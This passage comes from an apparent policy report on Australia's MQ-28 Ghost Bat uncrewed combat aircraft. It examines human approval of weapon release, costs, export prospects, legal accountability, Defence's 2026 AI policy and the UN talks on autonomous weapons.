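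There are also usually more people near a target on the ground. Whoever approves the attack has to judge what the target is, who is around it and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. Identifying the target is hard when buildings, trees or smoke block part of a sensor's view. Whether the harm is acceptable also depends on what the attack would achieve, which a camera cannot show.

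This problem grows with the time between release and impact. If an operator authorises an attack on a missile launcher parked beside a road 50 kilometres away, the bomb will glide for several minutes. If the launcher drives off in that time and a bus stops in the same place, a GBU-39/B will still go to the coordinates it was given and hit the bus, even though a human was in the loop at release. The newer GBU-53/B has a seeker that can follow a moving vehicle, which reduces the problem of old coordinates, but the weapon's software then has to keep tracking the right vehicle.

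Staff on a test range can clear people from the area and choose a known target. The Point Mugu drop therefore tested the last steps of an attack but, on the public evidence, not the earlier step of identifying the target.

### The American rule on weapon release

The US Air Force has stated its position on approval more explicitly than Boeing has. When it announced that the YFQ-44A had fired an AMRAAM at a digital target in July 2026, it said that its CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the purchase, said the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

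Those statements are compatible if the operator decides to fire and the software only carries out the steps, much as the Ghost Bat timed its own missile release. How much the operator has decided depends on the parameters. An order to fire at a particular aircraft within ten seconds would leave the software almost no choice, while an order to fire at any hostile aircraft in an area within the next hour would let it select the target and the moment, even though a pilot would have set the parameters in both cases. The Air Force did not give the parameters for the July test or state how broad they may be.

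The American rule is at least a public commitment that covers a whole programme. For the Ghost Bat, Colin Miller of Boeing, the manufacturer, said after the bomb drop that such aircraft could adapt to new missions "while keeping humans firmly in control". The Australian Government's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), which announced the missile shot and the money for operational aircraft, does not mention human control over weapons.

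### Eighteen aircraft and a date of 2028

Australia has contracted for 18 Ghost Bats: eight Block 1, nine Block 2 and one Block 3. It ordered the last seven (six Block 2 and the Block 3) in December 2025.

The December announcement included about A$1.4 billion in funding. Arthur (2026), in *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*, put the contract for the seven new aircraft at A$754 million (US$534 million), a little over half of that total. The government did not break down the rest in its announcement.

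Arthur reported that the RAAF was on course to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. Reaching ten means counting the single Block 3, which the government calls a prototype, with the nine Block 2s. Newdick's report on Valiant Shield treats Block 2 as a step towards a "fully operational" Block 3. The 2028 force would thus be small and made up almost entirely of the less capable version.

Reports disagree about the state of Block 2 production. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* reported that Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, expected the first aircraft by the end of 2026. In February Arthur reported that it was in ground tests and would fly soon. In June Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*, wrote that a Block 2 on show in Berlin had already flown trials, but two weeks later Newdick wrote that Boeing was still building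 the first one. Boeing is moving production from Melbourne to a new factory at Wellcamp, near Toowoomba in Queensland, which it plans to open in 2027. If the new factory has to supply many of the aircraft, it will have little time to do so before the service date.

### Block 3

Block 3 is the version Boeing is offering for export. Its wingspan is about 25 per cent larger, which would increase it from the original 7.3 metres to about 9.1 metres. Boeing says it can carry an extra 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms) of fuel, weapons and equipment. Breaking Defense's *Drone wingmen face off at Berlin Air Show* (2026) gives the internal load as two AMRAAMs or four small-diameter bombs, twice what Arthur had reported in February. Newdick and Rogoway add that it would also have three external weapon stations.

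The internal bays matter because a missile or bomb under the belly reflects radar and gives away an otherwise stealthy aircraft. With its weapons inside, a Ghost Bat could go further into defended airspace. An enemy is most likely to jam the link to the operator there, so any rule that a person must approve each shot will be hardest to follow with the version best suited to attacking in that airspace.

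hartpunkt's *Unbemanntes Kampfflugzeug Vengeance startet Luft-Luft-Rakete aus internem Waffenschacht* (2026) reports that General Atomics and the US Air Force launched an air-to-air missile from the internal weapons bay of a YFQ-42 in November 2026. The YFQ-42 is an American competitor to the Ghost Bat and the other CCA that the US Air Force has chosen for production. The Ghost Bat has so far released weapons only from its external pylon.

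### What a Ghost Bat costs

Australia wants the MQ-28 to cost a tenth as much as a crewed combat aircraft. Boeing advertises the same target, and Arthur reported that the company believed it could meet it. The known figures are well above that target. The December contract averages A$108 million (US$76 million) for each of the seven aircraft, though this is not a unit price because the contract also funds the development of Block 3.

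Aeronautics Magazine's *Boeing and Rheinmetall Partner to Offer MQ-28 Ghost Bat* gives a price of US$30 million per aircraft, though a single trade magazine is weak evidence. At that price, a crewed aircraft would have to cost US$300 million for the Ghost Bat to be a tenth of its price. An F-35A costs over US$80 million before spares and support, and a tenth of that is about US$8 million. Larger orders should bring the Ghost Bat's price down, but probably not to US$8 million if Joyce's estimates for sensors and missiles are right.

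The price will determine whether the RAAF can buy as many aircraft as Boeing's original case depended on. Conroy has spoken of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. The RAAF has 72 F-35As and 24 Super Hornets, so it would need at least 288 uncrewed aircraft. Buying 288 Ghost Bats at US$30 million each would cost about A$12 billion, but the government plans to spend at least A$4.3 billion on uncrewed aircraft of every kind over the decade. Unless the price falls a long way, most of the 288 will have to be cheaper aircraft.

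### Orders and offers

Australia is the only country with a publicly announced order for the operational aircraft. Boeing came closest to a second customer in Germany, which wanted CCAs by 2029. In March 2026, Boeing and the German arms company Rheinmetall partnered to offer it the Ghost Bat. *Rheinmetall and Boeing partner MQ-28 Ghost Bat for Germany* (Barton, 2026) named two likely competitors: a version of the Valkyrie from Airbus and Kratos, and the CA-1 Europa from Helsing and Grob. At the Berlin air show in June, Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, said the company was still negotiating with the government and expected to reach the final stage of contract talks by 2027.

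In October Germany dropped its plan for a quick purchase. Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, reported that a wider competition would probably run into the next decade. Boeing may still compete, but its offer to Germany is no longer a reason to forecast large production runs before 2030.

Other countries have gone no further than talks or tests. Boeing has named Japan as a possible customer, and Japanese, Canadian and New Zealand forces had a chance to see the aircraft at Valiant Shield. Indian officers received a briefing on it in Queensland. The US Air Force has used at least one Ghost Bat for research, and the US Navy, which took part in the bomb test, has shown interest without committing to a purchase. At the Farnborough air show in July, Boeing (2026) announced partnerships with three foreign companies to work on the aircraft, but these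 did not include purchases.

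## 2020 to 2026: the argument over human control

Campaigners objected to the aircraft before it flew. Caldwell (2020) wrote in *Australia out of the loop* that there was "great cause for concern" because projects like Loyal Wingman were going ahead without a guarantee of meaningful human control over lethal force. Caldwell was writing for SafeGround, an Australian non-profit that wants a ban on "killer robots". Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean, roughly, that a person decides what to attack and whether to attack it, and has enough time and information to judge, but governments have not agreed on a definition.

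Official statements supported Caldwell's complaint that a promise of human control was missing, although Caldwell knew little about the aircraft and called the prototypes "fully autonomous" when none had flown. In 2017 Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, had said there would "always be human interaction with autonomous systems". A person could meet that standard by switching the weapon on. General Angus Campbell, chief of the Defence Force, told a Senate hearing in October 2019 that there was "no one answer" to where the human is in such a system.

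A second warning came from within the military in November 2021, when Regan Ho wrote in The Forge, a website of the Australian Defence College, that Loyal Wingman could become Australia's first fully autonomous lethal weapon. Ho believed that the existing design could patrol an area and engage threats with little or no supervision, but cited only a news article about the 2019 unveiling, when Boeing's publicity did not mention weapons. Ho was mainly concerned about later versions that might operate for tens of hours without anyone approving their decisions.

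### Who would answer for an unlawful attack

Suppose a future Ghost Bat, on patrol with nobody approving its shots, mistakes a medical flight for a bomber and destroys it. Ho considers three candidates for blame and finds a difficulty with each:

- **The programmer.** Unless the programmer was negligent or malicious, blaming them is like blaming a gun manufacturer for a murder. The more the software decides for itself, the less its programmer could have predicted.
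- **The machine.** It caused the deaths, but it does not understand what it did, and punishing it would achieve nothing.
- **The commander.** The law holds commanders responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew about and failed to stop or punish. A machine cannot commit a crime, so a commander who sent it out in good faith may have nothing to answer for.

A joint committee of the Australian parliament heard both sides of this argument in two inquiries into Defence's annual reports. The parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* covers the first, in which the Australian Human Rights Commission warned of a "responsibility vacuum". Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, replied that the state that chose to use the weapon would still be responsible where no individual had the intent required for a crime. The committee agreed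 with Liivoja.

State responsibility can bring compensation, but it does not put anyone on trial. Even when people make every decision, a state may compensate victims' families without prosecuting anyone, as the United States did after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. It paid the families without admitting liability. Autonomous weapons would widen this gap between compensation and prosecution.

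Michael Ryan, a retired major general, was more optimistic at the second inquiry, which is covered in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. He said armies have thousands of years of experience in overseeing subordinates and need to adapt it for AI. Ho rejects the comparison because a weapon, unlike a human subordinate, cannot be guilty. The experience Ryan describes is useful for deciding how far to trust a system and how to check its work, but it does not settle whom to punish.

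Ho's problem hardly arises for the Ghost Bat as tested, because an identifiable operator authorised each weapon. The law can treat that person much as it treats a pilot who fires a missile. If the software had released the missile at something other than the authorised target, investigators would have had to look beyond the operator, as they would with a faulty missile from a crewed jet. Glen Schafer, a former head of Trusted Autonomous Systems, says in Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that systems can record every data point and decision. Investigators could use such records to find out what went wrong, but the records might not prove that anyone was guilty.

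### The moral line

Some critics would object even if the machine never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that a weapon without meaningful human control delegates life-and-death decisions to a machine, which "crosses a dangerous line". Better software would not address that objection, but it could address some practical ones, such as Caldwell's example of a machine that identifies fighters by their guns and attacks a child who has picked one up.

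The Human Rights Commission's argument about proportionality is partly moral and partly practical. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Commission told the first inquiry that AI arguably can never make this comparison because it cannot understand the value of human life. One reply is that a commander can make the judgement beforehand and the machine can apply it. That might work for a patrol over empty ocean, where a commander can be confident that no civilians are present, but it is much less convincing for a bomb aimed at a lorry in a town, where the people nearby change from minute to minute.

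The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024) suggested that the name "Ghost Bat", after a predator, gave the impression of a lethal autonomous weapon, though the Commission admitted that this was unclear. This argument about the aircraft itself was weaker than the Commission's earlier points, because a name chosen in a staff competition is not evidence of what the software can do.

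SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) offers a better test. It defines a killer robot as one whose operator does not have to determine "where, when or against what" it uses force. By this definition, the Ghost Bat that fired the missile in December 2025 was not a killer robot, because people chose the target, an operator approved the attack, and the software chose only the moment of release.

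Critics therefore argue that no rule would keep the current aircraft under human control. Byrne (2026), in *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, contrasted Australia's lack of limits with a September 2025 speech to the UN Security Council in which Penny Wong, the foreign minister, said that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Byrne, who coordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Australia, found no Australian policy that put this into effect. The Human Rights Commission had already asked for a national policy and definition, and for a ban on lethal systems that cannot work with an "informed human in the loop".

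### The government's case

Defence told the first inquiry that international law already regulates autonomous weapons. Defence relies on what it calls a "system of controls", layers of policy and procedure that apply throughout a weapon's life. On this view, a person's approval at the moment of firing is one safeguard among several. Engineers also limit what the software can do, lawyers review the weapon, and commanders decide where it may operate and what it may attack.

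The best example in favour of this approach is the Close-In Weapon System already on Australia's warships, which, as Ho notes, can automatically shoot at threats that match a preset profile. An incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds, so requiring a person to approve every shot would make the gun much less useful. But the gun defends a small area around one ship against a narrow class of targets, while the Ghost Bat ranges much further and may meet airliners. A government could allow the gun to fire automatically and still require a person to approve the aircraft's shots.

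The main legal safeguard is the Article 36 review, required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". According to the Australian Human Rights Commission, specialists in Defence's Directorate of Operations and Security Law establish whether the item is a weapon, describe its normal use and technical details, and assess it against legal principles. Defence says it also reviews weapons after material modifications and will not deploy any weapon it cannot use lawfully.

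The Commission accepts that these reviews are valuable but notes that states do not have to publish the results and that no mechanism enforces the duty to conduct them. It also repeats a British parliamentary inquiry's concern that a weapon could make its review out of date by learning in service. That concern does not apply to the Ghost Bat as Boeing described it in 2019, because the learning ended before take-off. Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, told Powell that designers mostly avoid weapons that learn from their engagements because the risk is too great.

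Software updates are a more immediate problem. Engineers could change how a Ghost Bat chooses an intercept, or whether it waits for authorisation, without touching the airframe. Changing whether it waits ought to count as a material modification, but smaller changes could add up, and Defence's own lawyers decide which ones need a review. RAND Australia, a research organisation, told the second inquiry that the military had added a "functional review" for autonomous systems and AI to its guide. That could help Defence catch such changes, but outsiders still could not check the result.

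Even a perfect Article 36 review would not create a rule about human approval. Lawyers could conclude that a Ghost Bat that fires by itself is lawful over a closed area of ocean but unlawful near a city, and approve it with restrictions. Caldwell argued that Australia would lose nothing by ruling out fully autonomous weapons, because they would break the law and honest reviewers would always reject them. This argument holds only if such weapons are unlawful in every setting, which the government has not accepted.

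### What parliament accepted

The first inquiry's committee decided that existing law, particularly Article 36, was adequate for AI and autonomous weapons. It urged Defence to train people in the systems' limitations and to develop ways to test the systems before they entered service.

Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the RAAF's head of capability, told the second inquiry on 19 November 2025 that the Ghost Bat was "semi-autonomous" and that "we always have a person in control of it". The missile shot 19 days later was consistent with his statement. But Hogan was describing current practice, and "in control" could mean either in the loop or on the loop.

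In the Parliament of Australia's report on that inquiry, the committee acknowledged receiving "limited evidence" of how Defence ensures that it complies with international policy, yet said it was satisfied that the military was meeting its obligations. That conclusion should not carry much weight, given how little evidence the committee had. The committee also recommended that the government ensure that its regulation of autonomous systems is "fit for purpose", but did not propose a minimum level of human control.

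### The March 2026 policy

A month after Byrne's article, the Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). The policy requires the department and the armed forces to use AI lawfully, follow principles such as reliability and explainability, and match their controls to the risks. At each stage of its life, a system must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it. Officials must document each transfer of that responsibility.

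The arrangement resembles custodianship of a Ghost Bat in flight, but lasts for years. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers, however, are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, not the operator in a Wedgetail. Everyone remains accountable for their own decisions, so the operator could not blame the officer for a reckless shot. The policy partly closes Ho's gap, since someone in Defence must answer for the system even if nobody has committed a crime.

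The policy does not set the limit that Byrne wanted. The Accountable Officer must ensure that each system has an appropriate "control model", and the examples range from a human in the loop or on the loop to machines teaming with other machines. No clause requires a person to approve each weapon release. The officer responsible for the Ghost Bat could therefore replace approval with supervision, subject to the law and the required risk controls, and the policy would not require Defence to announce the change. Australia still has no equivalent of the US Air Force's public rule on weapon release.

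*Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, published in The Conversation on 25 March 2026, compared the policy to "a statement of intent". It found little on how the services would carry out the policy and no detail on testing, whereas Britain had appointed officers for responsible AI in each part of its defence ministry. It also praised Australia for mandating legal reviews of AI in weapons, but the policy's wording is a little weaker than that. Staff must seek legal advice on whether and when a review is necessary, while the duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36.

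The person giving the approval may also need more guidance. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines an officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The officer has no written doctrine for the decision and has to invent a way to check the information.

### Baker's objection: the radio link

Baker doubts that requiring a human in the loop solves the ethical problem. Baker told Powell that a human in the loop needs a reliable link to the weapon, and that a military with such a link could simply pilot the weapon remotely.

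The December shot shows why the second half of that argument does not follow. Autonomy reduces the need for communications and operators even when a person approves every shot. A remote pilot who steers by hand needs a fast, nearly continuous connection and can usually fly only one aircraft. The Ghost Bat needed four major commands, each of which could be a short message. During a ten-minute intercept, a remote pilot would need the link throughout, while the Ghost Bat could lose it for nine minutes and still receive its order to fire. In June 2025, one Wedgetail operator had already handled two real aircraft and a simulated one.

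Baker's premise is harder to dismiss, because the link has to work when the operator authorises the attack, and the aircraft may be closest to enemy jammers then. For the approval to be well informed, the operator also has to see what they are approving, which takes more than a short message. In December a Super Hornet supplied much of that information. A later Ghost Bat that went ahead alone would have to send back its own radar tracks or images, which would bring its communication needs closer to those of a remotely piloted aircraft.

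With a human in the loop, the Ghost Bat must hold its fire if its link fails after it has committed to an intercept but before the operator authorises the shot. Its designers still have to choose whether it then continues towards the target, breaks off or returns to its patrol. If it continues, it may come within range of an enemy's weapons while unable to fire its own.

A link failure after authorisation is more troubling because the aircraft already has permission to fire and nobody can withdraw it. Designers could make the permission expire after a few seconds, which would limit the danger but might cause the aircraft to miss a good opportunity to fire. Joyce's remark that the MQ-28 cannot yet make lethal decisions independently implies that it would hold fire if the link failed before authorisation, but does not establish what it would do if the link failed afterwards. Nor does the December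 test, because the order arrived and the aircraft fired. The 2026 policy requires Defence to make AI systems resilient to interference and provide for the risk of failure, but does not prescribe what a weapon should do when its link fails.

### Automation bias

A working link does not ensure that the operator exercises judgement. RAND Australia told the first inquiry that even trained and experienced people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own assessment. Baker says nobody really understands whether a human in the loop would make a meaningful difference to outcomes. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* whether operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices", people who merely press the button.

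This is the critics' most relevant argument for the Ghost Bat as tested, because it applies even when a person approves every shot. In the December test, a fighter crew had already identified the target, so the operator was right to approve the shot. The test could not show whether the operator would have refused if the system had mistaken an airliner for a bomber.

Defence could measure how much crews rely on the software by occasionally showing them a wrong target in simulation and counting how often they approve it. It could then repeat the trial with one, three and six aircraft per operator, since people with less time to check may rely more on the software. Lauren Sanders, who gave evidence to the first inquiry, said that commanders need training in what their systems cannot do, and that each system in the targeting process needs independent testing. Those measures should reduce over-reliance,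 but without results from such simulations, Defence could learn little from a count of human approvals about how much judgement people exercised.

### Australia at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. They decide by consensus at meetings in Geneva, so any one state can block an agreement. Australia has taken part throughout but has opposed a new binding treaty. In 2019 it told the other governments that there was no need for a specific ban "at this time", and in 2023 it told the UN General Assembly that the time was "not yet ripe" for negotiating binding rules.

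Australia has nevertheless voted for resolutions that call for progress. In November 2023 it supported one that stressed the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons. SafeGround reports that the following year Australia was among the states that tried to narrow another resolution. In November 2025 it was one of 156 countries that voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution supporting work in the CCW towards negotiations. It joined a group of states insisting that any negotiations take place within the CCW and not prejudge the outcome. Byrne reports that 44 countries told a CCW meeting that month that they were ready to move towards negotiations, and that Australia did not endorse their paper.

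A reasonable argument for staying in the CCW is that the United States, Russia and Israel take part, and a treaty without them would leave out some of the countries most likely to build these weapons. But the CCW works by consensus, so each of them has a veto. That is largely why governments went outside the CCW to write the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Australia joined even though the United States and Russia did not. Human Rights Watch cites Australia's part in the landmine and cluster munition treaties as a precedent Australia should follow.

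The Geneva talks ended in a compromise on 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that governments agreed to spend up to two years developing rules, which could be binding or optional. Because the CCW needs consensus, Australia must at least have been willing to let the decision pass, but it could do so without dropping its opposition to a binding treaty.

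SafeGround wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. A Ghost Bat could probably remain in service under such a treaty if it waited for an informed operator to approve each attack, but it might not if it chose its own targets over a wide area. The two years end in November 2028, and the RAAF plans to have its first operational Ghost Bats that year.
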